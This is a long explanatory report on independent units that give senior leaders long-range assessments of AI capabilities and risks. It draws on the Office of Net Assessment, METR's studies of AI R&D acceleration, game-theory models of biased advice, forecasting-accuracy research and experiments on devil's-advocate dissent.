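# Independent units that give senior leaders long-range assessments of AI capabilities and risks

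## What these units do and why leaders want them

Heads of government, ministers and the chief executives of AI companies make decisions whose results depend on what artificial intelligence will be able to do years later. A government commits money to power stations and chip factories based on how fast it expects the technology to move. A company decides how heavily to guard a model that it has not yet trained. These decisions have to be made before the facts are known, and most of the information that reaches leaders comes from people with a programme to defend, such as a department that wants its budget renewed or a research director who wants to start the next training run. These people can mislead without lying, because they choose what to pass on and usually know more than the person above them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that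 the leaders of a hypothetical government project to build very powerful AI would depend on what their technical teams report, because those teams work with the models and would learn of a new danger first.

An assessment unit is a small standing staff that judges a situation and its prospects for a senior leader or board, known as its principal. It does not run programmes or make policy. Its main product is long-range assessment, a judgement about developments several years ahead. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973 to compare American military strengths, weaknesses and trends with those of rivals. The office had a dozen or so staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Department of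 Defense's *Guidance* (2015), a two-page memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to the office's director, shows what a principal wants from such a unit. The Secretary asked for "unfiltered insights", especially where they challenged the Secretary's own thinking, and for "uncomfortable questions" that nobody in the department was asking. Unfiltered here means that no official in between can edit, delay or block what the unit delivers.

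*Mind the Gap* (Chilukuri, 2024) uses the decline of American chip manufacturing to argue that a government with thousands of analysts still needs a dozen more in a separate assessment unit. The American share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and few people in Washington raised the alarm. Congress then voted $53 billion in subsidies to repair the damage. By Chilukuri's account, many agencies shared the job of watching such trends, but none was responsible for all of it. The intelligence agencies studied foreign technology but not American industry, and the Department of Commerce did roughly the reverse. The case shows a gap but not that an assessment unit would have filled it, since the Office of Net Assessment existed throughout the period. Chilukuri replies that the office looked at technology only as it affected the armed forces, and he grants that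 government experts often forecast wrongly.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments underuse the many existing AI predictions, threat models and scenarios because nobody turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers directed and checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a leader who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a particular decision would change that chance. They recommend asking instead how the outlook would change if the government invested, waited or negotiated. The job of these units is largely to ask such questions, which requires knowing both the technology and the decisions the leader faces.

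### What an assessment unit is not

These units are most easily confused with teams that test AI models. Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that studies advanced AI, carry out evaluations, which test what a particular model can do or tends to do. A typical evaluation might establish whether a given model can break into a given kind of computer network this month. A long-range assessment might address whether attackers or defenders will have gained more from AI by 2030 if the government does nothing, and what would change that outcome. A unit without test results is largely guessing, but a judgement about 2030 also depends on investment, rivals' choices and how quickly other organisations put the technology to use.

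AI companies commonly tie evaluations to thresholds. Hastings-Woodhouse describes their safety frameworks as sets of "tripwire capabilities", which trigger stronger safeguards or a halt when a model reaches them. A tripwire shows only that a model has reached a capability, and sometimes even that is unclear. METR, a Californian non-profit organisation that tests AI models, agreed with the AI company Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But even after seeing a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data, METR would say only that it was plausible those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

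An auditor or inspector checks past conduct against a rule. But an organisation can follow all its procedures and still be heading for trouble that they do not cover. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, internal auditors scrutinise how the project manages its risks, while a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development.

A policy staff drafts options, bargains over them with other departments and then defends the option that won. An official who has spent months persuading other departments to accept a policy is badly placed to report later that its premise was wrong. Chilukuri adds that the White House's security and science staffs lack the time, resources and political independence for long-range work. Official documents separate assessment from policymaking less clearly than the definition does. The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment*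 (2009), the directive that governed the Pentagon's office, allowed the director to issue departmental policy within the office's field.

Finally, there are advisory committees of outsiders. Their members can be distinguished and frank, but they have other jobs, and a committee that meets a few times a year cannot follow a decision from week to week. Committees are also usually set up because a subject has already caught somebody's attention, which is why Chilukuri calls them reactive. A committee that meets because ministers are already worried about AI cannot give them their first warning.

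### Six features of design

Units that fit the definition still differ considerably, and most disputes about them concern six features. A unit's charter, which may be a law, a directive or a company document, usually sets some of these and leaves the rest to custom.

The reporting line is the chain of people through whom findings reach the principal. Under the 2009 directive, the Director of Net Assessment reported directly to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense, which CNAS explains was meant to stop the bureaucracy from blocking findings or watering them down. Appointment and tenure rules determine who picks the head of the unit, how long that person serves, and who can dismiss them. The source of the budget matters as much as its size, because a unit that must ask the programmes it judges for money will soften its criticism of them. A direct reporting line does not protect a unit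 from its own principal. In March 2025 a later Secretary ordered the office closed and cancelled its research contracts.

Choice of topics is the unit's freedom to study what nobody has asked about. The 2015 memorandum sets five core tasks but also allows studies "that do not bear immediate fruit". A unit seems to need both kinds of work, because it would miss whatever its leaders had not thought to ask about if it only answered their questions, and leaders would soon stop reading its work if it only followed its own interests. Access is the right to see the data, models, documents and people that the work requires. In 2015 the Secretary offered access to all of the department's classified programmes, and to any meeting or briefing that the Secretary or Deputy attended and the director thought useful.

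A unit's publication terms determine who besides the principal may read its assessments. Secrecy makes it easier for the unit to be candid but harder for others to catch its errors. Units often have to accept secrecy to get access. When METR studied Anthropic's internal research in autumn 2026, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published account. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to state whether its findings depended on the removed material.

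### Why AI is a hard subject

A frontier AI laboratory, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, can use a model internally before anyone outside has seen it. Governments can see little of this use. Companies choose whether to share information about it, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that the lack of information hinders policymakers in assessing risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this information gap between developers and outsiders from gaps in scientific understanding, and closing the scientific gaps would not close it. The laboratories also own the records that a long-range assessor would most like to see. Sarma and colleagues note that these are the ones showing how far AI is speeding up AI research itself,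 such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes.

The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that scores on an index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

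The supporting evidence is much harder to judge. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Even METR, which saw the redacted evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Some of the other evidence is weak. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. In an earlier METR experiment, which Sarma and colleagues recount, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster when the tools had made them 19 percent slower.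 That experiment tested 2025 tools and does not refute the newer figure, but a senior leader who received the twelvefold estimate from an enthusiastic research director would want an adviser who knew about the experiment.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a second measurement, based on the company's own records. It estimates that in March 2026 OpenAI's AI agents completed 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that in October they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied widely by task, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing certain kinds of software for running models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to the work.

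The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to question the faster forecasts. Those forecasts rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original series as four months. Naam replies that the tasks in such tests are tidy, unlike real research, and that at an 80 percent success rate the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts predict. METR's newer tests give him some support. When models had to design evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of the designs useful.

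Both sides may be right about what they measured. Benchmark scores can rise twice as fast as before while performance on untidy work improves slowly. The companies may also differ. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR's estimate of the doubled pace comes from Anthropic alone. An assessor would need the same records from several competing firms to settle the matter for a head of government.

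AI benchmarks become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, dates from 2020, when the leading model scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. By 2023 a model had reached 86.4 percent, and later models scored so closely that the test could hardly distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks now often reach this point within two years of release, and some within months. METR has had to add far longer and more open-ended tasks to its test suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A unit that wants to compare this year with the year before last may find that no single test covers both.

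The assessments also look years ahead. In a 2015 memorandum, the Secretary asked for a comparison of military advantage from 2000 to 2030, half of which was still to come. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including heads of laboratories, expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, within one to four years. They also cite a large survey of experts whose median estimate for a similar milestone was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Opinion has moved again since METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than even chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He also warns that a plan that fails if the crucial events come after 2027 is no better than one that fails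 if they come that year.

Sarma and colleagues point out that an annual report will come too late to be useful if the short estimates are roughly right. A unit that takes a year to hire staff and obtain their security clearances will have used a quarter of a four-year horizon before it writes anything. Long-range assessment also becomes more like evaluation when "long" means three years, because the model being tested this month matters more to the assessment. The two still differ, since the principal also has to know what to do.

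No one can yet check who is good at forecasting AGI. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can't be measured for AGI forecasts until AGI has happened. Forecasters with a good record on short-range, well-defined questions may do badly on long-range, vague ones. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 past predictions about AI in which the experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and just like earlier forecasts that had failed. They recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, which is sound advice but difficult to follow because those organisations hold the data.

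### The available evidence

No published study appears to have tested an AI assessment unit directly, for instance by comparing the decisions of leaders who had one with those of similar leaders who did not. Such units are hard to study because they are few and new, and much of what they write is confidential. The available evidence comes mostly from related subjects, including theory about how reports change on their way up a hierarchy and experiments on forecasting and assigned dissent. Statistical studies compare organisations whose watchdogs report to different people. These studies can isolate one design feature at a time, but seldom in a setting much like an AI laboratory or a prime minister's office. Histories of older units in defence, civilian government and business cover the whole design, but the cases are few and cannot be rerun. The evidence on AI itself consists of early observations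 of the bodies that governments and laboratories have set up, and the texts of charters and proposals, which are better evidence of what their drafters feared than of what happened afterwards.

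## Theory: why reports are distorted on the way up

An adviser who knows more than the leader and wants a slightly different decision has a reason to distort the report, and a leader who knows this has a reason to discount it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information still gets through. In the best-known version of its model, the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser sees the number and sends the leader a message, which the leader cannot check. The leader then chooses an action, also a number. The leader's loss is (action − state)², and the adviser's is (action − state − b)², where b is the adviser's bias, which both of them know. The message affects these losses only through the action. The two agree that a higher state calls for a higher action and disagree only about how high it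 should be. Two central bankers might similarly agree that a recession calls for lower interest rates but disagree about how low.

### A worked example

Suppose the state is the share of research tasks that AI will automate within two years, and a chief executive must decide how much automation to prepare for. The reporting team wants to start its next training run, so it wants the chief executive to believe the share is 0.1 lower than it is. Because of this disagreement, the team cannot credibly report exact figures. If the chief executive took figures at face value, a team that saw 0.6 would report 0.5. If the chief executive expected this and added 0.1 back, the team would subtract 0.2 instead, and the chief executive would soon learn nothing from the figures.

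The team can still report credibly if its messages are vaguer. With a bias of 0.1, it can send one of two messages, "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the chief executive acts on the midpoint of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A team that sees exactly 0.7 wants an action of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. At 0.65 it prefers to send the lower message and at 0.75 the higher, so it reports truthfully in both cases. A cutoff of 0.5 would not work, because the actions would then be 0.25 and 0.75, and a team that saw 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, and would falsely report "below 0.5".

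A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that each band must be longer than the one before it by four times the bias, so k different messages are possible only if the bias is smaller than 1/(2k(k − 1)). The limit is 1/4 for two messages and 1/12 for three. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the adviser's messages carry no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Sobel and Crawford's proof that such equilibria exist, but repaired it and confirmed the theorem.

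The reassuring message covers seven-tenths of the possibilities, while the alarming one covers only the top three-tenths. A leader therefore learns more from the alarming message, which the team would rather not send.

Each band adds its length cubed, divided by 12, to the expected squared error. The two bands give (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same figure for an upward bias of 0.1, which is the mirror image of this example. With no report, the chief executive would act on 0.5 and the error would be 1/12, or 0.083. An adviser with a bias of 0.02 can send five messages, with bands that shrink from 0.36 long at the bottom to 0.04 at the top. The error then falls to 0.0065.

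The team's bias also hurts the team itself. Its expected loss is the chief executive's loss plus the square of the bias, or about 0.041. If it could commit to telling the truth, it would lose only 0.01. On average it gains nothing by shading its reports, because the chief executive adjusts for the shading. Research directors who expect their leader to discount what they say therefore have a selfish reason to accept a unit that can check it.

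The leader can instead let the team decide within limits. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that this is the best rule for a leader who can commit to following it. In the example, the team would choose how much automation the company prepares for, but could not choose less than 0.1. The team would usually choose 0.1 too little, but it would use everything it knew.

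| What the chief executive relies on | Expected squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| Report from the team, bias 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| Decision by the team, with a floor of 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.09 |
| Report from an equally informed adviser, bias 0.02 | 0.0065 | 0.08 |

On these numbers, an adviser who knows as much as the team beats delegation with a floor only if its bias is below about 0.026, roughly a quarter of the team's, so an adviser only slightly more neutral than the team adds little. The comparison also depends on the squared loss, which treats preparing too little and preparing too much as equally bad. A leader who fears a catastrophe from preparing too little would set the floor higher or keep the decision rather than accept a steady error in that direction.

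Other assumptions fit AI badly. No team knows what share of research tasks AI will automate in two years, so some of the error in its report will be honest. The programmers in METR's experiment who misjudged their own speed were not trying to mislead anyone. Leaders also seldom know how biased a team is, or even in which direction. The same research director may exaggerate the next model's abilities when asking for computing power and play them down when asking for permission to train it. Finally, a leader can check some claims about AI against test results and logs. Blume and colleagues describe related models in which lying makes the adviser worse off, and in some of these the adviser ends up revealing everything. That is a reason to give a unit access to the underlying records, since a team risks little by making a false report that nobody can check.

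### Intermediaries

Findings about AI usually pass through several people before they reach a chief executive or a prime minister. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies a chain of intermediaries who all want to influence the final decision. As long as nobody in the chain acts at random, adding intermediaries never improves the information, and their order makes no difference. A message gets through only if everyone in the chain would rather pass it on than replace it with another. *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) proves that making intermediaries more biased in the direction they already lean can only shrink the set of possible outcomes.

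How much harm an intermediary does depends on what they know. Suppose the team is neutral, but the research director above it wants the chief executive to believe the figure is 0.1 lower. If the director knows only what the team reports, the chief executive can still learn which of five equal bands the figure falls in. Replacing "0.4 to 0.6" with "0.2 to 0.4" would lower the chief executive's figure by 0.2, which is as far from what the director wants as the honest report is, so the director gains nothing by changing it. The expected squared error is only 0.0033. But a director who can read the team's data, and is the chief executive's only source, can make the same small distortions as a biased team could, and the error goes back up to 0.031. Research directors in AI laboratories can normally read the data. A right to deliver findings unedited is therefore worth most when the official it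 bypasses is an expert with a stake in the decision.

An assessment unit is an intermediary between the leader and the people who hold the data. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a neutral go-between who only relays or censors information adds no value in this model, because the informed party could have done the same alone. A government unit that summarises what the laboratories choose to tell it is in roughly this position. It can add value by getting its own access, or by combining information that no single source holds. Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, considers a manager whose employees each know part of the answer, and finds that the manager should group employees with similar biases. In an earlier version, *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information*, the best arrangement under simple conditions has a single intermediary who talks directly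 to the manager. That comes closer to a case for an assessment unit than anything in the one-adviser model, but it assumes that the manager can decide who talks to whom, a power that a head of government does not have over private companies.

Intermediaries can also help by being unpredictable. Blume and colleagues show why, using a channel that garbles one message in 126. When their result is reversed to fit the example, reports distinguish three bands instead of two: below 0.68, from 0.68 to 0.96, and above 0.96. Every garbled message looks like the most alarming one, so the chief executive responds to an alarm with 0.90 instead of 0.98, and this milder response makes the team willing to raise it. Ambrus and colleagues find that intermediaries who randomise can also improve on direct communication, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that a neutral mediator has to add noise to be of any use.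 But in the example, the error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Goltsman and colleagues also show that when the bias is below 1/8, two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the best mediator, so a leader would do better to talk to the team twice than to hire someone to add noise to its reports.

In all these models the adviser already has the information and chooses what to say about it, but AI teams often choose the test as well. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, a game-theory paper that the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school announced for a seminar, models a sender who must convince each person in a chain before reaching the final decision-maker. One natural strategy is to aim at whoever is hardest to persuade. If an AI team does this, a sceptical official in the chain could help the leader by forcing the team to design a more demanding test, provided that the official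 can doubt the results but not withhold them.

### Staff who agree with the boss

Reports can also be distorted when nobody has a stake in the leader's decision. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models an employer who wants staff to work hard at finding things out but has no objective measure of how well they have done it. The employer relies instead on a supervisor, who judges an employee's findings by comparing them with an opinion the supervisor already holds. An employee who can guess that opinion has a reason to move the report towards it. For example, an analyst whose evidence points to 0.7, and who suspects that the supervisor believes 0.4, will report something in between. The supervisor then takes the report as independent support for a figure that partly reflects the supervisor's own opinion.

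Prendergast concludes that an employer may do best to give up performance pay to keep staff honest, even though they will then work less hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the employer has to choose, and describe contracts under which an employee both works hard and tells the truth. A government would struggle to write such a finely tuned contract for the head of a twelve-person office, and usually relies on cruder tools, such as a fixed term and a salary that does not depend on the leader's approval.

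The yes-man problem seems to be more of a concern in long-range AI work than in most fields. The unit's forecasts cannot yet be scored, so the leader must judge the unit mostly by impression, and agreeing with the leader makes a good impression. Leaders can reduce the pressure to agree by withholding their own estimate until the unit has delivered its assessment, though leaders who give speeches about AI have already made theirs public.

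### Paid advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that a leader may do better with two advocates than with a neutral investigator. Suppose the leader must choose between two changes of policy and leaving things as they are, and can reward investigators only according to the decision that follows. A neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the leader with no reason to change anything, and so does one who does no work and finds nothing. The leader therefore cannot reward the first without also rewarding the second. Two advocates avoid this problem because each gains if the decision goes their way, and so has a reason to look for evidence.

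A chief executive could apply this by asking one team for the best case that AI will automate most research within two years and another for the best case that it will not. Both teams are needed because a single advocate with access to the leader only adds a bias, as critics later said Pentagon analysts did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The teams also need roughly equal access to evidence, and in AI the side that wants to go ahead usually owns the records. Advocates may hide evidence that hurts their case, so somebody must be able to check for omissions. The model assumes that advocates respond to the reward, but experiments would have to show whether people argue well for a position that a manager has assigned to them.

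An assessment unit can stay neutral if the leader judges it by the evidence it gathered on each side instead of by the decision that follows. Leaders often do not have time to read that evidence.

### Distance, closeness and the reader

People who study intelligence agencies have long argued about how close analysts should be to policymakers. Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early analytical work, is usually cited in favor of keeping some distance, because analysts who share a policymaker's daily concerns may come to share the policymaker's hopes. Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis in the 1980s and later the agency itself, argued for closeness because analysts who do not know what policymakers are deciding produce work of little use to them.

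In terms of the advice model, distance lowers the adviser's bias but may also lower how much the adviser knows. If the chief executive in the worked example could hear from only one source, the biased team's two vague messages would be more useful than estimates from a completely unbiased unit that typically misses by more than 0.18.

For AI, the question has two parts, because the policymakers and the data are in different places. A unit near a prime minister's office will know which decisions are coming but will learn nothing there about a laboratory's unreleased models. A unit inside a laboratory will see the models but risks adopting the laboratory's view of them. Kent's worry seems to apply more strongly to the laboratory, and Gates's argument to the prime minister's office.

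Richard Betts, a political scientist, has argued that intelligence failures are often the fault of those who read warnings rather than those who write them. The advice model allows for this, since however small the bias, there is always an equilibrium in which the leader ignores every message and the adviser, knowing this, puts nothing useful into them. A direct reporting line can get messages to the leader but cannot make the leader pay attention to them. Requiring the leader to answer major assessments in writing might help a little. But readers who ignore a warning are not always at fault, since some writers do not say which decision should change or by when.

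## Experiments: how well people forecast and whether assigned dissent helps

The advice models assume that the adviser has useful knowledge. Experiments can test whether anyone knows much about events several years ahead. Most of them use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Suppose an analyst gives an 80 percent chance that a rival laboratory will release a new model this year, and a 30 percent chance that a government will ban exports of a certain chip. The laboratory releases its model, but the government does not ban the exports. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, an average of 0.065. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.25.

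Lower Brier scores are better, and analysts get their lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes that an event has probability p but reports f can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term reflects the analyst's uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. An analyst who believes 70 percent but reports 50 percent to please a research director can expect 0.25 instead of 0.21. This penalty discourages misreporting only if somebody keeps the scores and the questions are resolved while the analyst still has the job.

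Forecasters need discrimination as well as calibration to score well. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not. If 12 percent of the countries on a list will acquire nuclear weapons, a forecaster who gives each country a 12 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a leader decide which ones to watch.

### Political experts and intelligence analysts

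Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected probability forecasts from political specialists for years and published the results in 2005. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, they beat undergraduates but barely beat a rule that gave three possible outcomes equal chances. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields or simple extrapolation from past frequencies. They also say that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. Most of the forecasts came due within five years, so the 2005 results cannot show that longer forecasts are futile.

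Later tournaments sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, had more encouraging results. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. Some participants forecast better than others, and did so more consistently over time than luck would explain. The more accurate forecasters tended to have greater cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Accuracy was also higher among people trained in probabilistic reasoning and among those who worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. The head of a unit can arrange both the training and the teamwork.

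The closest evidence on a real assessment unit comes from Canada. The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes policy-neutral assessments of foreign developments for the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, and for other senior officials. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had given the forecasts numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports. Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened and agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts in a sample they both judged.

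The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. A forecaster who knew in advance what share of the events would happen, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, against about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's 2005 study. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

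The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by moving 75 percent to 90 and 25 percent to 10, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they tested this correction on the same forecasts they derived it from, and they warn other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasting record. A new AI unit would have no such record for some time.

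Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts did better than Tetlock's experts partly because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers, while the experts were anonymous. But the two groups answered different questions. The Canadian analysts wrote their own, and some were easy, such as whether either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and scored 2,013 that used verbal probabilities such as "likely". It rejected easy topics as the main explanation for the analysts' accuracy, partly because the reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest. That does not make the scores comparable across studies. To show whether tournament forecasters or intelligence analysts are more accurate, a study would need both groups to answer the same questions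 at the same time.

The Canadian results offer little evidence about long-range assessment. The forecasts covered at most about a year, and accuracy did not differ noticeably between those under six months and those over. Mandel and Barnes also left out the 15 percent of the division's judgments that took the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". A leader choosing between policies needs these judgments, but they are hard to score because X often does not happen. The study also does not separate the analysts' skill from the benefit of the secret material they could read, so it does not measure how much inside access helps.

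The secretariat left the numbers out of the finished reports, so the senior officials who received them never saw the numbers. Words can mislead a leader even when the estimate behind them is sound. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a plan to invade Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

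### Forecasts that run for 25 years

Only a few studies have followed forecasts for as long as an AI unit might need. Tetlock and colleagues revisited forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

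On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other respondents (lower is better). When specialists put the chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others, so they were not just predicting proliferation more often. They also beat a rule that gave every candidate the true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 to the others' 0.092. Errors also grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

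The samples were tiny, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Respondents spent about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest 10 percent, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a chance of success, and that the period was calm. The study suggests that some 25-year forecasts by some experts contain information.

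A unit that studies AI would face questions of both kinds. Data centres and chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide, so they are somewhat like a nuclear weapons programme. A breakthrough in training methods or a change in a government's position on regulation seems more like a secession. If that comparison holds, a principal should trust a unit's ten-year estimate of computing power more than its ten-year estimate of what AI will be able to do.

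The study also found that respondents who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance over five years mostly gave 10- and 25-year figures that were too low to fit their five-year figure. A unit can correct this error with arithmetic. If an event has the same chance f each year, its chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. For example, a 5 percent yearly chance that somebody steals a laboratory's most advanced model comes to about 23 percent over five years. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for AI, but a forecaster who rejects that assumption should be able to say whether the risk is rising or falling.

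Averaging several people's estimates helped most over the longest period. At 25 years a simple average did slightly better than a more sophisticated method, perhaps because by then the respondents differed mainly in random error. A staff of twelve could average its estimates this way with very little effort if its members wrote them down separately before discussing them.

Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to judge. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. No weapon was used, so the specialists got better scores. Had one been used by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where a lower score is better.

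Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions. The penalty is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, where f is the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. If the catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3. The logarithmic score therefore gives the first adviser a stronger reason not to round a small risk down to zero. Under both rules, however, each year without a catastrophe favors the first adviser, and a leader who judged the two on their record would gradually stop listening to the second.

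### Sincere and assigned dissent

Paid advocates of the kind Dewatripont and Tirole describe also have to change minds, and people may listen differently to someone playing a part. In the usual form of assigned dissent, a manager asks one group member to act as devil's advocate and attack the option the others prefer. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Schwenk's 1990 research summary found better judgments among people who had heard a devil's advocate than among those who had not.

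The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed, in experiments she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had scripted every message that a participant saw from the others. In some groups, one of these supposed colleagues made identical arguments for a large award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

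Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then listed more balanced thoughts about the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position. This difference between the two kinds of dissent does not establish Nemeth's conclusion that a devil's advocate has the opposite of the intended effect. To show that an advocate makes people more stubborn than they already were, she would have to compare the participants who faced one with the groups that heard no dissent.

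Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate's own beliefs matter. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. Some participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some did not know either way, but this made no difference. Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. One advocate held the same view as the sincere dissenter, was known to hold it and used the same words, so being asked to argue was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth's explanation is that people cannot persuade someone playing a role to change position, so they do not engage with that person as they would with a real opponent.

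The pattern also appears outside the university. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Groups whose members had disagreed beforehand were less inclined to look only for evidence that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups that had to decide repeatedly how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less likely to keep backing a losing choice.

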